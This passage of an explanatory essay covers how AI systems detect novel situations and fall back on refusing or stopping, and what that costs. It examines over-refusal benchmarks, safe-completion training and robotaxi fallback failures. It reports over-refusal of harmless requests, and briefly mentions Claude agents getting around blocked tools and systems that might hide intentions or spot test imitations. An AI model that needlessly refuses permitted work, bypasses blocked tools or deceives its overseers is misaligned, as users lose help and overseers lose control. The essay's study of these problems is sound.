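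New wording need not mean new substance. A thousand people may ask how to poach an egg in a thousand different ways, and the same recipe will answer them all. But changing a single word can also change the substance of a question. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares "How do I blow up a balloon?" with "How do I blow up a house?" A detector for open-ended use has to ignore nearly all novelty and react to a small part of it, so it has to tell which differences matter.

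### The price of never being wrong

A cautious system could ask questions to try to learn which differences matter. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which MIRI's agenda drew on, defines a model in which these questions can be counted. In each round, the environment picks an input, possibly the worst one for the learner, and the learner either answers or abstains. If it abstains, it sees the right answer, possibly with noise. If it answers and is wrong by more than a tolerance ε, the whole run counts as a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a limit δ. The total number of abstentions must also stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

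Some tasks need few abstentions. In one of their examples, a bar has 20 regular customers. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight but does not know who the two are. There are 1,048,576 possible groups, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to abstain once for each. But there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. If the owner abstains only when the remaining possibilities disagree, each outcome seen after abstaining rules out at least one of them, so 379 abstentions are enough. The owner can then predict the outcome for groups that have never met.

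When answers are noisy, a learner has to abstain more often before it can be confident. If the right answer to a single question varies at random, as when someone wants coffee on some mornings but not others, the learner has to estimate a probability. To estimate it within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the standard method abstains 738 times on that one question.

Other tasks require many questions even without noise. Suppose a house contains 2^20 (1,048,576) objects, and the robot may move all of them except one. Nothing about the other objects indicates which one is forbidden. A robot that must never be wrong has to ask about each object until it finds the forbidden one. In the worst case it asks 1,048,575 questions, since the last object must then be the forbidden one. If it meets the objects in random order, it still asks roughly 524,000 questions on average.

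A robot that is allowed one mistake never has to ask which object is forbidden. It can treat every object as harmless until it breaks the forbidden one and learns the rule. This is acceptable if the mistake only scratches a table, but not if it breaks the vase, because that is the loss the developer wanted to prevent.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out the exchange rate in general. If the learner has a finite set H of possible rules and may make k mistakes, it needs at most

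(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. The table shows the result for 2^20 possible rules, using the slightly tighter bound of |H| − 1 where the learner may make no mistakes.

| Mistakes the learner may make | Most abstentions it needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |

To make at most one mistake, the learner keeps a pool of all the rules that fit what it has seen. For each new input, it counts how many rules give each answer. If fewer than 1,024 rules are in the minority, it answers with the majority, and otherwise it abstains. Every abstention removes at least 1,024 rules from the pool, so there can be at most 1,024 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake means that the true rule was in the minority, which leaves fewer than 1,024 candidates. From then on, the learner abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree, which adds at most another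 1,024 abstentions.

These are worst-case limits for any set of rules, and a particular set may need far fewer abstentions. The method also has to keep track of every rule in the pool, which soon becomes impractical. Most of the abstentions come from allowing no mistakes, since allowing one lowers the limit by more than a million and allowing a fourth lowers it by 48.

### Mistakes in the safe direction

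"Knows What It Knows" learning forbids a robot both from wrongly declining to move a milk carton and from wrongly moving the vase. A fail-closed design allows the first kind of mistake, and for some tasks this makes an enormous difference.

Suppose the developer can list 40 features of a normal kitchen, such as a dry surface, an upright mug and white light. Only some of them matter for safety, and the robot has to learn which. It may proceed if all the features that matter are normal. Li, Littman and Walsh point out that a learner that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions to learn this sort of rule for n features, which is about a million for 40 features. Better algorithms would not remove this bound, because it limits the number of abstentions, but they might overturn the evidence that conjunctions are hard for PQ learners.

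A method from Sayedi and colleagues, adapted to this setting, brings the number down to 40. If a feature known to be important has changed, the robot halts. If every changed feature is known to be irrelevant, it carries on. If exactly one undecided feature has changed, it asks, and learns from the answer whether that feature is important. If two or more have changed, it halts without asking. When such a halt turns out to be needless, all the undecided features involved must be irrelevant, so the robot settles at least two at once. Questions and needless halts together never exceed 40, and the robot never proceeds when it should have stopped.

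A robot can therefore learn which differences matter with few needless halts if the developer can list the features and whether each one matters doesn't depend on the others. Someone also has to tell the robot afterwards which halts were needless. The method cannot detect a danger that nobody put on the list. Without such features, as in the house with one forbidden object, a fail-closed robot would needlessly refuse to move up to a million harmless objects.

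### Rare dangers and common false alarms

Real detectors are imperfect, and their usefulness depends heavily on how common the danger is. The better combinations of guard model and novelty detector on the MOOD benchmark caught about 45% of unsafe conversations on average, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. Suppose a chatbot with such a monitor receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful in a way that its training did not cover. The monitor catches 450 of these. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, producing 9,990 false alarms. Only about one in 23 of its flags is correct.

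Moving the threshold changes both the share of harmful requests the detector catches and its false-alarm rate. We can estimate by how much if we assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the detector catches 45% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught, out of 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
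|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 187 | 15.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 450 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 711 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 99,900 | 821 | 0.8% |

As the setting becomes stricter, each additional harmful request caught brings more false alarms. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds about 34 false alarms per additional catch, going from 1% to 5% adds about 153, and going from 5% to 10% adds about 454. Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how many needless refusals the developer would accept to stop one harmful answer. Accepting 454 may be well worth it to block instructions that could help start an epidemic, but 34 is too many to block a rude poem.

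Two of the assumptions favor the detector. First, novel harms could be rarer than one in 1,000. If there were only 100 in the million requests, the detector would catch 45 and raise almost exactly as many false alarms as before. Second, the 1% rate is for familiar safe requests, and a detector can do far worse on harmless requests that are new, as one of the MOOD monitors did with conversations in Swahili. If 1% of the harmless requests were of a kind the detector always flagged, false alarms would roughly double, to about 19,900.

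The 1% setting produces 10,440 flags, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 870 hours. A chatbot that refused every flagged request would need no reviewers, but it would turn down nearly 10,000 acceptable requests.

### How often language models refuse harmless requests

Researchers began to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in 2023. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first benchmark for it as XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as one would expect if developers had mainly moved a threshold.

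Current models have almost solved the first of these tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models in August 2026 and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The six refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests. The gap is possibly because developers have had years to train on prompts like those in XSTest. If so, a good XSTest score would be weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of harmless requests.

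Refusal rates also differ widely between models. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, a routine task in drug research. The prompts in each set describe the same task for different proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one from a toxin or microbe under the strictest controls. In May 2026 they gave every prompt five times to each of 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

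A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at telling dangerous proteins from ordinary ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for the most dangerous proteins minus the rate for ordinary ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more prompts about ordinary proteins without refusing more of those about the most dangerous ones.

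Some of these refusals may not come from the model itself. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code. They take this as a sign of a few standard refusals at the level of the service, not of reasoning about each case. Jordan found that when Claude Opus 5 received the hardest prompts from OR-Bench, a filter on incoming requests did most of the blocking. Such a filter is a separate detector, so retraining the model would not correct its false alarms.

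For an agent, one false alarm can waste a whole job. Weidener and colleagues note that in automated protein design, a refusal at any step ends the process. If a job has ten steps and the model needlessly refuses 5% of the time at each, independently, only about 60% of acceptable jobs finish.

### A cause in the training data

A model may refuse a harmless request because it has learned the wrong signs of danger. Kim and Kim traced part of this problem to the wording of safety training data. A typical training example pairs a harmful request with a stock apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of the harm. The apology is nearly the same for every request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to alarming words alone.

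To test this, they trained four small models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on apologies with explanations. It answered 71% after training on explanations without apologies, and 80% when those explanations also named the particular action, such as counterfeiting money.

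Without the apologies, the model was slightly less safe. The share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 2% on one collection but rose from 2% to 6% on another. This is still a much better trade-off than a lower threshold would usually give. The model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it could reduce false alarms with few extra misses. The experiment used small models and few examples, and it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal in large commercial models has the same cause.

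The way a model refuses also affects how bad the refusal is for the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 16 models mostly refused harmful requests in explicit and moralising terms. If a model replies in the same way to a harmless request, it withholds the answer and also accuses the user of wanting something wrong. The paper also cites research in which users found brief denials more frustrating than replies that explained the problem or offered something else.

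### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals for GPT-5 in 2025. It had trained its earlier models to comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this goes wrong, using two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more sinister. Its response depended on the user's apparent intention, although the danger came from the details in the answer.

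With safe completions, training rewards the model for the answer it gives. One grader scores the answer's safety s from 0 to 1 according to a written policy, and another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is the product,

r = h · s.

A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is completely safe but hardly helps, so its reward might be 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous quantities and refers the user to a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.6, the highest of the three, so training makes the model more likely to answer this way.

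Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher where the user's intention was unclear and ten points higher where it was malicious, and its safe answers were also more helpful. On prompts related to biological weapons, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

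The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in that training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. However, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests for help with crime, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less serious.

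This approach shifts part of the work from detecting a novel situation to acting well in one. The model has to judge whether a particular answer would help someone do harm, and it can examine the whole answer. It doesn't have to determine whether the request is unfamiliar or what kind of person sent it, so new wording matters less. A new kind of harm is still a problem, because the graders apply a policy written with known harms in mind. The method also suits text better than actions such as deleting a folder, where an agent can't leave out the dangerous part and do the rest.

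Safe completions can also make false alarms less burdensome. At a stricter threshold, the detector in the earlier calculation produced 153 more false alarms for each additional catch. If each of those 153 users received a useful partial answer that was a tenth as burdensome as a refusal, the total burden would equal that of about 15 refusals. A developer could then justify a more sensitive setting.

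### Whether good dispositions could do without a detector

A system that routinely behaved well in new situations would not need to notice that they were new. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a case for this possibility in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith says they expect training to produce a tangle of strange motives that happen to fit the training data, and expect those motives to lead to catastrophe once a powerful system meets different conditions.

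Carlsmith accepts that the motives may well be strange. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Schmonesty is built like "saferous" in the coffee robot example, but Carlsmith is more hopeful, because the cases where the two concepts differ need not be ones the system will actually meet. One can trust two honest people with the accounts even if they disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases.

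Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. They recognise most cats in pictures unlike those in training, even though they don't recognise cats as people do and can be fooled by alterations that no person would notice. He thinks that rejecting forbidden actions may be a similar task. The system only has to recognise dishonest actions well enough to rule them out. It doesn't have to search for the most honest action possible, which would tend to exploit any flaw in its concept of honesty. He adds that current chatbots follow instructions fairly well in unfamiliar conversations, and that people who count the chatbots' failures as evidence should count their successes too.

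Yudkowsky and Soares's general objection, as Carlsmith presents it, is that too many different rules fit any limited set of training data. He replies that, by this argument, learned systems should also fail in the many cases where they generalise well. But he concedes several points that weaken the comparison with cats. A system that could do catastrophic harm has to be far more reliable than an image classifier. A system that pursues a goal hard will also tend to search for any route its prohibitions leave open, whereas classifying a photograph of a cat involves no such search. The Claude agents that got around blocked tools to finish their tasks are a mild example of this behaviour. Carlsmith's optimism also assumes that the training data are accurate and that the system isn't hiding its intentions. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the motives of AI systems that are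 smarter than people.

Carlsmith also doesn't rule out a role for detectors. He argues that good conduct may generalise well enough, without claiming that it generalises better than detection, and he cites no experiment that measures the two together. The guard models on MOOD had to classify conduct as acceptable or not, which is close to the task he has in mind, and their judgement generalised poorly to unfamiliar failures.

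### Learning from harmless novelties

Developers can revise a detector or a disposition over time by adding each false alarm to the training data as an example of a harmless novelty. How well this works depends on how widely each correction generalizes. If one correction prevents all further false alarms about a feature, as in the kitchen with 40 features, false alarms soon become rare. If harmless novelties have little in common, like the million objects in the house, users will get new false alarms indefinitely. Each correction also widens the range of inputs that the detector accepts, which could let through a harmful request that resembles the harmless one.

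Harmless novelties are also useful for testing dispositions. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith imagines an AI that must never press a certain button, even though pressing it would help with almost any task. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Before it does, the developers can keep fans of several other teams out of training and check that the AI still doesn't press the button when it meets them. If it passes each time, there is little reason to expect that meeting a Dolphins fan would make it press the button.

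The test is convincing because one group of fans is much like another. Carlsmith warns that the step from harmless situations to dangerous ones may not resemble any step that developers can rehearse. A situation is dangerous because it gives the system an opportunity that the harmless ones lacked, such as real control over money or weapons, and a capable system may recognise an imitation. He adds that training away one bad response can produce another elsewhere, so developers keep having to fix new faults. If the first real failure would be catastrophic, they cannot learn from it as the robot learned from breaking the one forbidden object.

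## When stopping or asking for help is not safe

False alarms are tolerable only if the fallback is safe. Driverless cars are a good test case because developers have to specify the conditions in which the cars may drive, the usual fallback is to stop, and regulators collect reports of what happens on the road.

### From leaving scope to standing still

The car industry calls a system's scope its operational design domain. Following European rules, *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) defines this as the operating conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. It can limit the area, weather, time of day and type of road. When the system reaches one of these limits or develops a fault, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the car into a minimal risk condition. The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the SAE International standard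 that defines levels of driving automation. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) describes it as a condition that reduces crash risk when a trip cannot or should not be completed. Usually the car stands still with its hazard lights on. At the levels that include robotaxis, the system must reach this condition without a human driver.

If a car travelling at 30 metres per second enters fog it was not designed to drive in and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. For at least that long, it has to keep driving in conditions it has just recognised as too difficult for it. It also has to work out which sensors still give usable data, choose a stopping place, check that the way there is clear and perhaps cross a lane of traffic.

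Stopping safely is itself a way of acting in a novel situation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without analysing the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the vehicle may not end up in a low-risk state. The entry *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) in the CCAM Taxonomy, a European glossary, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions and notes that a system capable of one may not be capable of the other.

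It is also unclear what counts as success. An essay from Stanford CIS (2022), a centre for internet law, describes a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The car can't tell whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear, so the best it can do is stop in its lane. Under J3016, stopping there could qualify as a minimal risk condition, because the standard lets the condition vary with the system's failure. A badly designed car that can only stop in its lane would then always count as successful. The essay proposes judging the car by where a working driving system could have stopped, which in this case is the shoulder.

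Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including combinations of events that nobody imagined. They point out that the manoeuvre leaves the car in the least risky condition available, which may still be unsafe, and that regulations contain little about what should happen next. A remote operator, possibly after a long idle spell, may have to understand the scene through the car's cameras, judge whether the original problem has gone and approve a way back into traffic. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, although they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

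### Three cases

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi could not stop in time and hit her too, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. It then tried to pull over, dragged her forward and stopped on top of her.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that one subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response. The car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*, Cruise told the regulator that the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and so chose to pull over.

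The system detected a collision, which is all a yes-or-no detector would have reported, but misclassified it, and the fallback then added to the harm. Cruise could not have avoided the problem by always using the same response, because a car that stays in a busy lane after a minor knock may cause a second crash. To choose the right response, the system had to detect that a person was lying in front of the car.

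Cruise estimated that a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than Cruise's estimate. Faults in a fallback can be as hard to find by testing as faults in ordinary driving.

The second case began on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to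 go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Some answers came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion.

The cars detected the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, but their fallback of waiting for confirmation caused problems in heavy traffic. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively, which suggests that it considered many of the requests unnecessary. It did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays.

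In the third case, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on 5 November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

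Here the cars kept driving, so the fallback apparently never began. Either they did not recognise the closure or they did not act on it. Similar incidents had happened in the spring, including one night when seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June it had updated every driverless car to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it might be in one, but the November incidents still happened. Construction zones are not an unknown unknown, since Waymo had already studied its failures in them and issued a remedy. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed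 freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it was still working on the remedy.

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless good. Sataua reports that the company found its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles in four cities, found a similar reduction of 81%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Since no two of those miles were exactly alike, this is evidence that good driving can carry over to many small novelties.

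The record is less informative about fallbacks. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo's cars generally drive on surface streets, so the figures provide little evidence about freeways. Crash rates also leave out harm that a stationary car causes without a collision. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues collected reports of such cases in *When Stopping Fails* (2026). In Austin, for example, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved the robotaxi. Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping, the usual fallback, is based on the assumptions that less motion means less risk and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car.

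### When every car asks at once

Plaut hopes that one person could oversee many AI systems if each asked for help only when it needed to. This works as long as the requests are spread out. But copies of the same system have the same gaps in their training, so the same event will be new to all of them, and they may all ask for help at once.

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis in a city and ten remote staff, who spend two minutes on each request. Together they can answer 300 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. If the requests arrive independently, standard queueing formulas imply that only about one in 400 has to wait for a free staff member.

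Now the power fails, and each moving car asks once an hour. At first, requests arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour, more than three times what the staff can answer. After an hour about 440 cars are waiting. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 300 cars are still moving. In general, with N cars, a staff capacity of c requests an hour and q requests an hour from each moving car, the number of cars waiting settles at

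N − c/q,

provided that the cars would otherwise ask for more help than the staff can give. Dividing that number by c gives the average wait.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars standing still | Average time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary day) | 3 | 2 minutes |
| 0.5 | 400 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 1 | 700 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 850 | 2 hours 50 minutes |

If every moving car asks for help once an hour, doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars waiting for 40 minutes each. Keeping up would take 34 staff, who would be busy only a tenth of the time on an ordinary day. The company could also get rid of the queue by making the cars ask less than 0.3 times an hour, which is the kind of remedy Waymo chose, but it would then be relying on the cars to behave well in the unusual conditions without help.

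The real situation can be worse than this calculation suggests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. He also speculates that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral. The event that makes a situation novel may also cut off help. The San Francisco outage, for example, disrupted mobile networks. Axios warns in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.

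### Stopping halfway and refusing to start

Stopping partway through a task can cause harm. If the coffee robot freezes while it is tilting a kettle, the water keeps pouring. A software agent that is moving a company's customer accounts to a new database might transfer half of them, switch the website to the new database and then stop at a record it doesn't recognise. Half the customers now can't log in, though all of them could before the agent started and would have been able to if it had finished. The agent correctly identified the record as unfamiliar, but it should not have stopped at that point.

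Refusing to start can also do harm if someone needs an answer and has to decide without it. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave 21 language models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The questions concerned lawful conduct, so every refusal was a false alarm. Most models refused none, and the highest rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. But Johns and colleagues say refusals tended to concentrate in questions with serious consequences, such as when troops may use force or how they must treat detainees.

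The evidence for this concentration is limited because there were so few refusals. Wrong answers were also a much larger problem. The model that refused nine questions answered roughly 16% of the others incorrectly, and an officer might have been better off if the model had refused those too. The results show that refusing can have a downside in such work, but not that answering is usually better.

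### Preparing the fallback

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by planning the fallback as carefully as the main task. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* recommends a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of degradation. A car with all its sensors might drive to a car park, one with fewer might head for the shoulder, and one that can barely sense its surroundings would stop in its lane. Kröger and Brettin also describe proposals to let a car continue within a narrower scope, such as at a lower speed in freezing conditions. The Simplex architecture guarantees that the fallback will work, but only if engineers can compute the states from which the fallback can recover the system.

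A prepared fallback is still designed for situations that somebody foresaw. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic signals and tested its procedure in real outages, but it had not prepared for so many requests at once. Bryant Walker Smith therefore calls for emergency planning that involves regulators and local officials and accounts for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

If an agent might have to abandon a task, it helps to make the steps reversible. The agent in the database example could copy every account first, leave the old database running and switch the website over only at the end. It could then stop at any unfamiliar record without affecting customers. Database software has long offered transactions, which either complete a group of changes or undo all of them. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and an agent has to know which ones these are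 before it can put them last.

Another remedy is to stop early, preferably before the task begins, so that the system does not have to make a good decision when it meets the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The car had detected the hazard, but slowing down was not enough. The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars were approved to drive, excluding times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

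Pausing service in advance means losing service on stormy days when the roads stay passable, and it requires some warning. Weather forecasts give warning of floods, but a power cut may come without any. In San Francisco, Waymo could pause its service only once the outage was under way. It then told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### When doing nothing is a sound default

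The expected cost of stopping has three parts:

cost of stopping = m + r · w + u,

where m is the expected harm on the way to the stop, r is the harm for each minute the system stands there, w is the expected wait in minutes, and u is the cost of leaving the task unfinished. Stopping is the better choice if this total is lower than the expected harm from carrying on. The basic guarantee that Goel and colleagues proved for SeqRejectron in effect sets all three parts to zero.

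Suppose a car is stopped at a dark traffic signal. The expected harm from crossing without confirmation is 10 units, blocking the lane does 1 unit of harm a minute, and m and u are negligible. If an answer takes two minutes, waiting does 2 units of harm and the car should ask. If it takes two hours and 20 minutes, waiting does 140 units of harm and the car should cross. The junction is equally unfamiliar in both cases, so a detector's threshold should depend partly on how long help will take. A threshold based on ordinary response times will be wrong in an emergency that delays help.

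Doing nothing is a sound default when each part stays small even in situations that the developer did not foresee. This requires four things:

- The system can stop from any state it may get into, without first having to understand what is new.
- The stopped state stays harmless until help arrives, even if that takes far longer than usual.
- It would still be harmless if every copy of the system stopped at the same time.
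- Nobody urgently needs the task done.

The coffee robot meets all four conditions when its gripper is empty, but not when it is holding a kettle. A robotaxi parked in its depot meets the first three, and usually meets the fourth too, except when the city needs it for an evacuation. A robotaxi on a freeway doesn't meet the first. A chatbot can safely refuse to write a poem, but it can't safely refuse to tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach.

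Developers can therefore make stopping or asking for help safe partly by choosing suitable tasks. An assistant that drafts payments for a person to approve can safely stop at any time, but one that makes the payments itself may leave a supplier unpaid if it stops. This limits what the system can do, and some of the most valuable work, such as flying an aircraft or monitoring a patient during surgery, can't be made safe to abandon. In such work, the system or someone ready to take over immediately has to be able to act well in the novel situation, at least until it is safe to stop.
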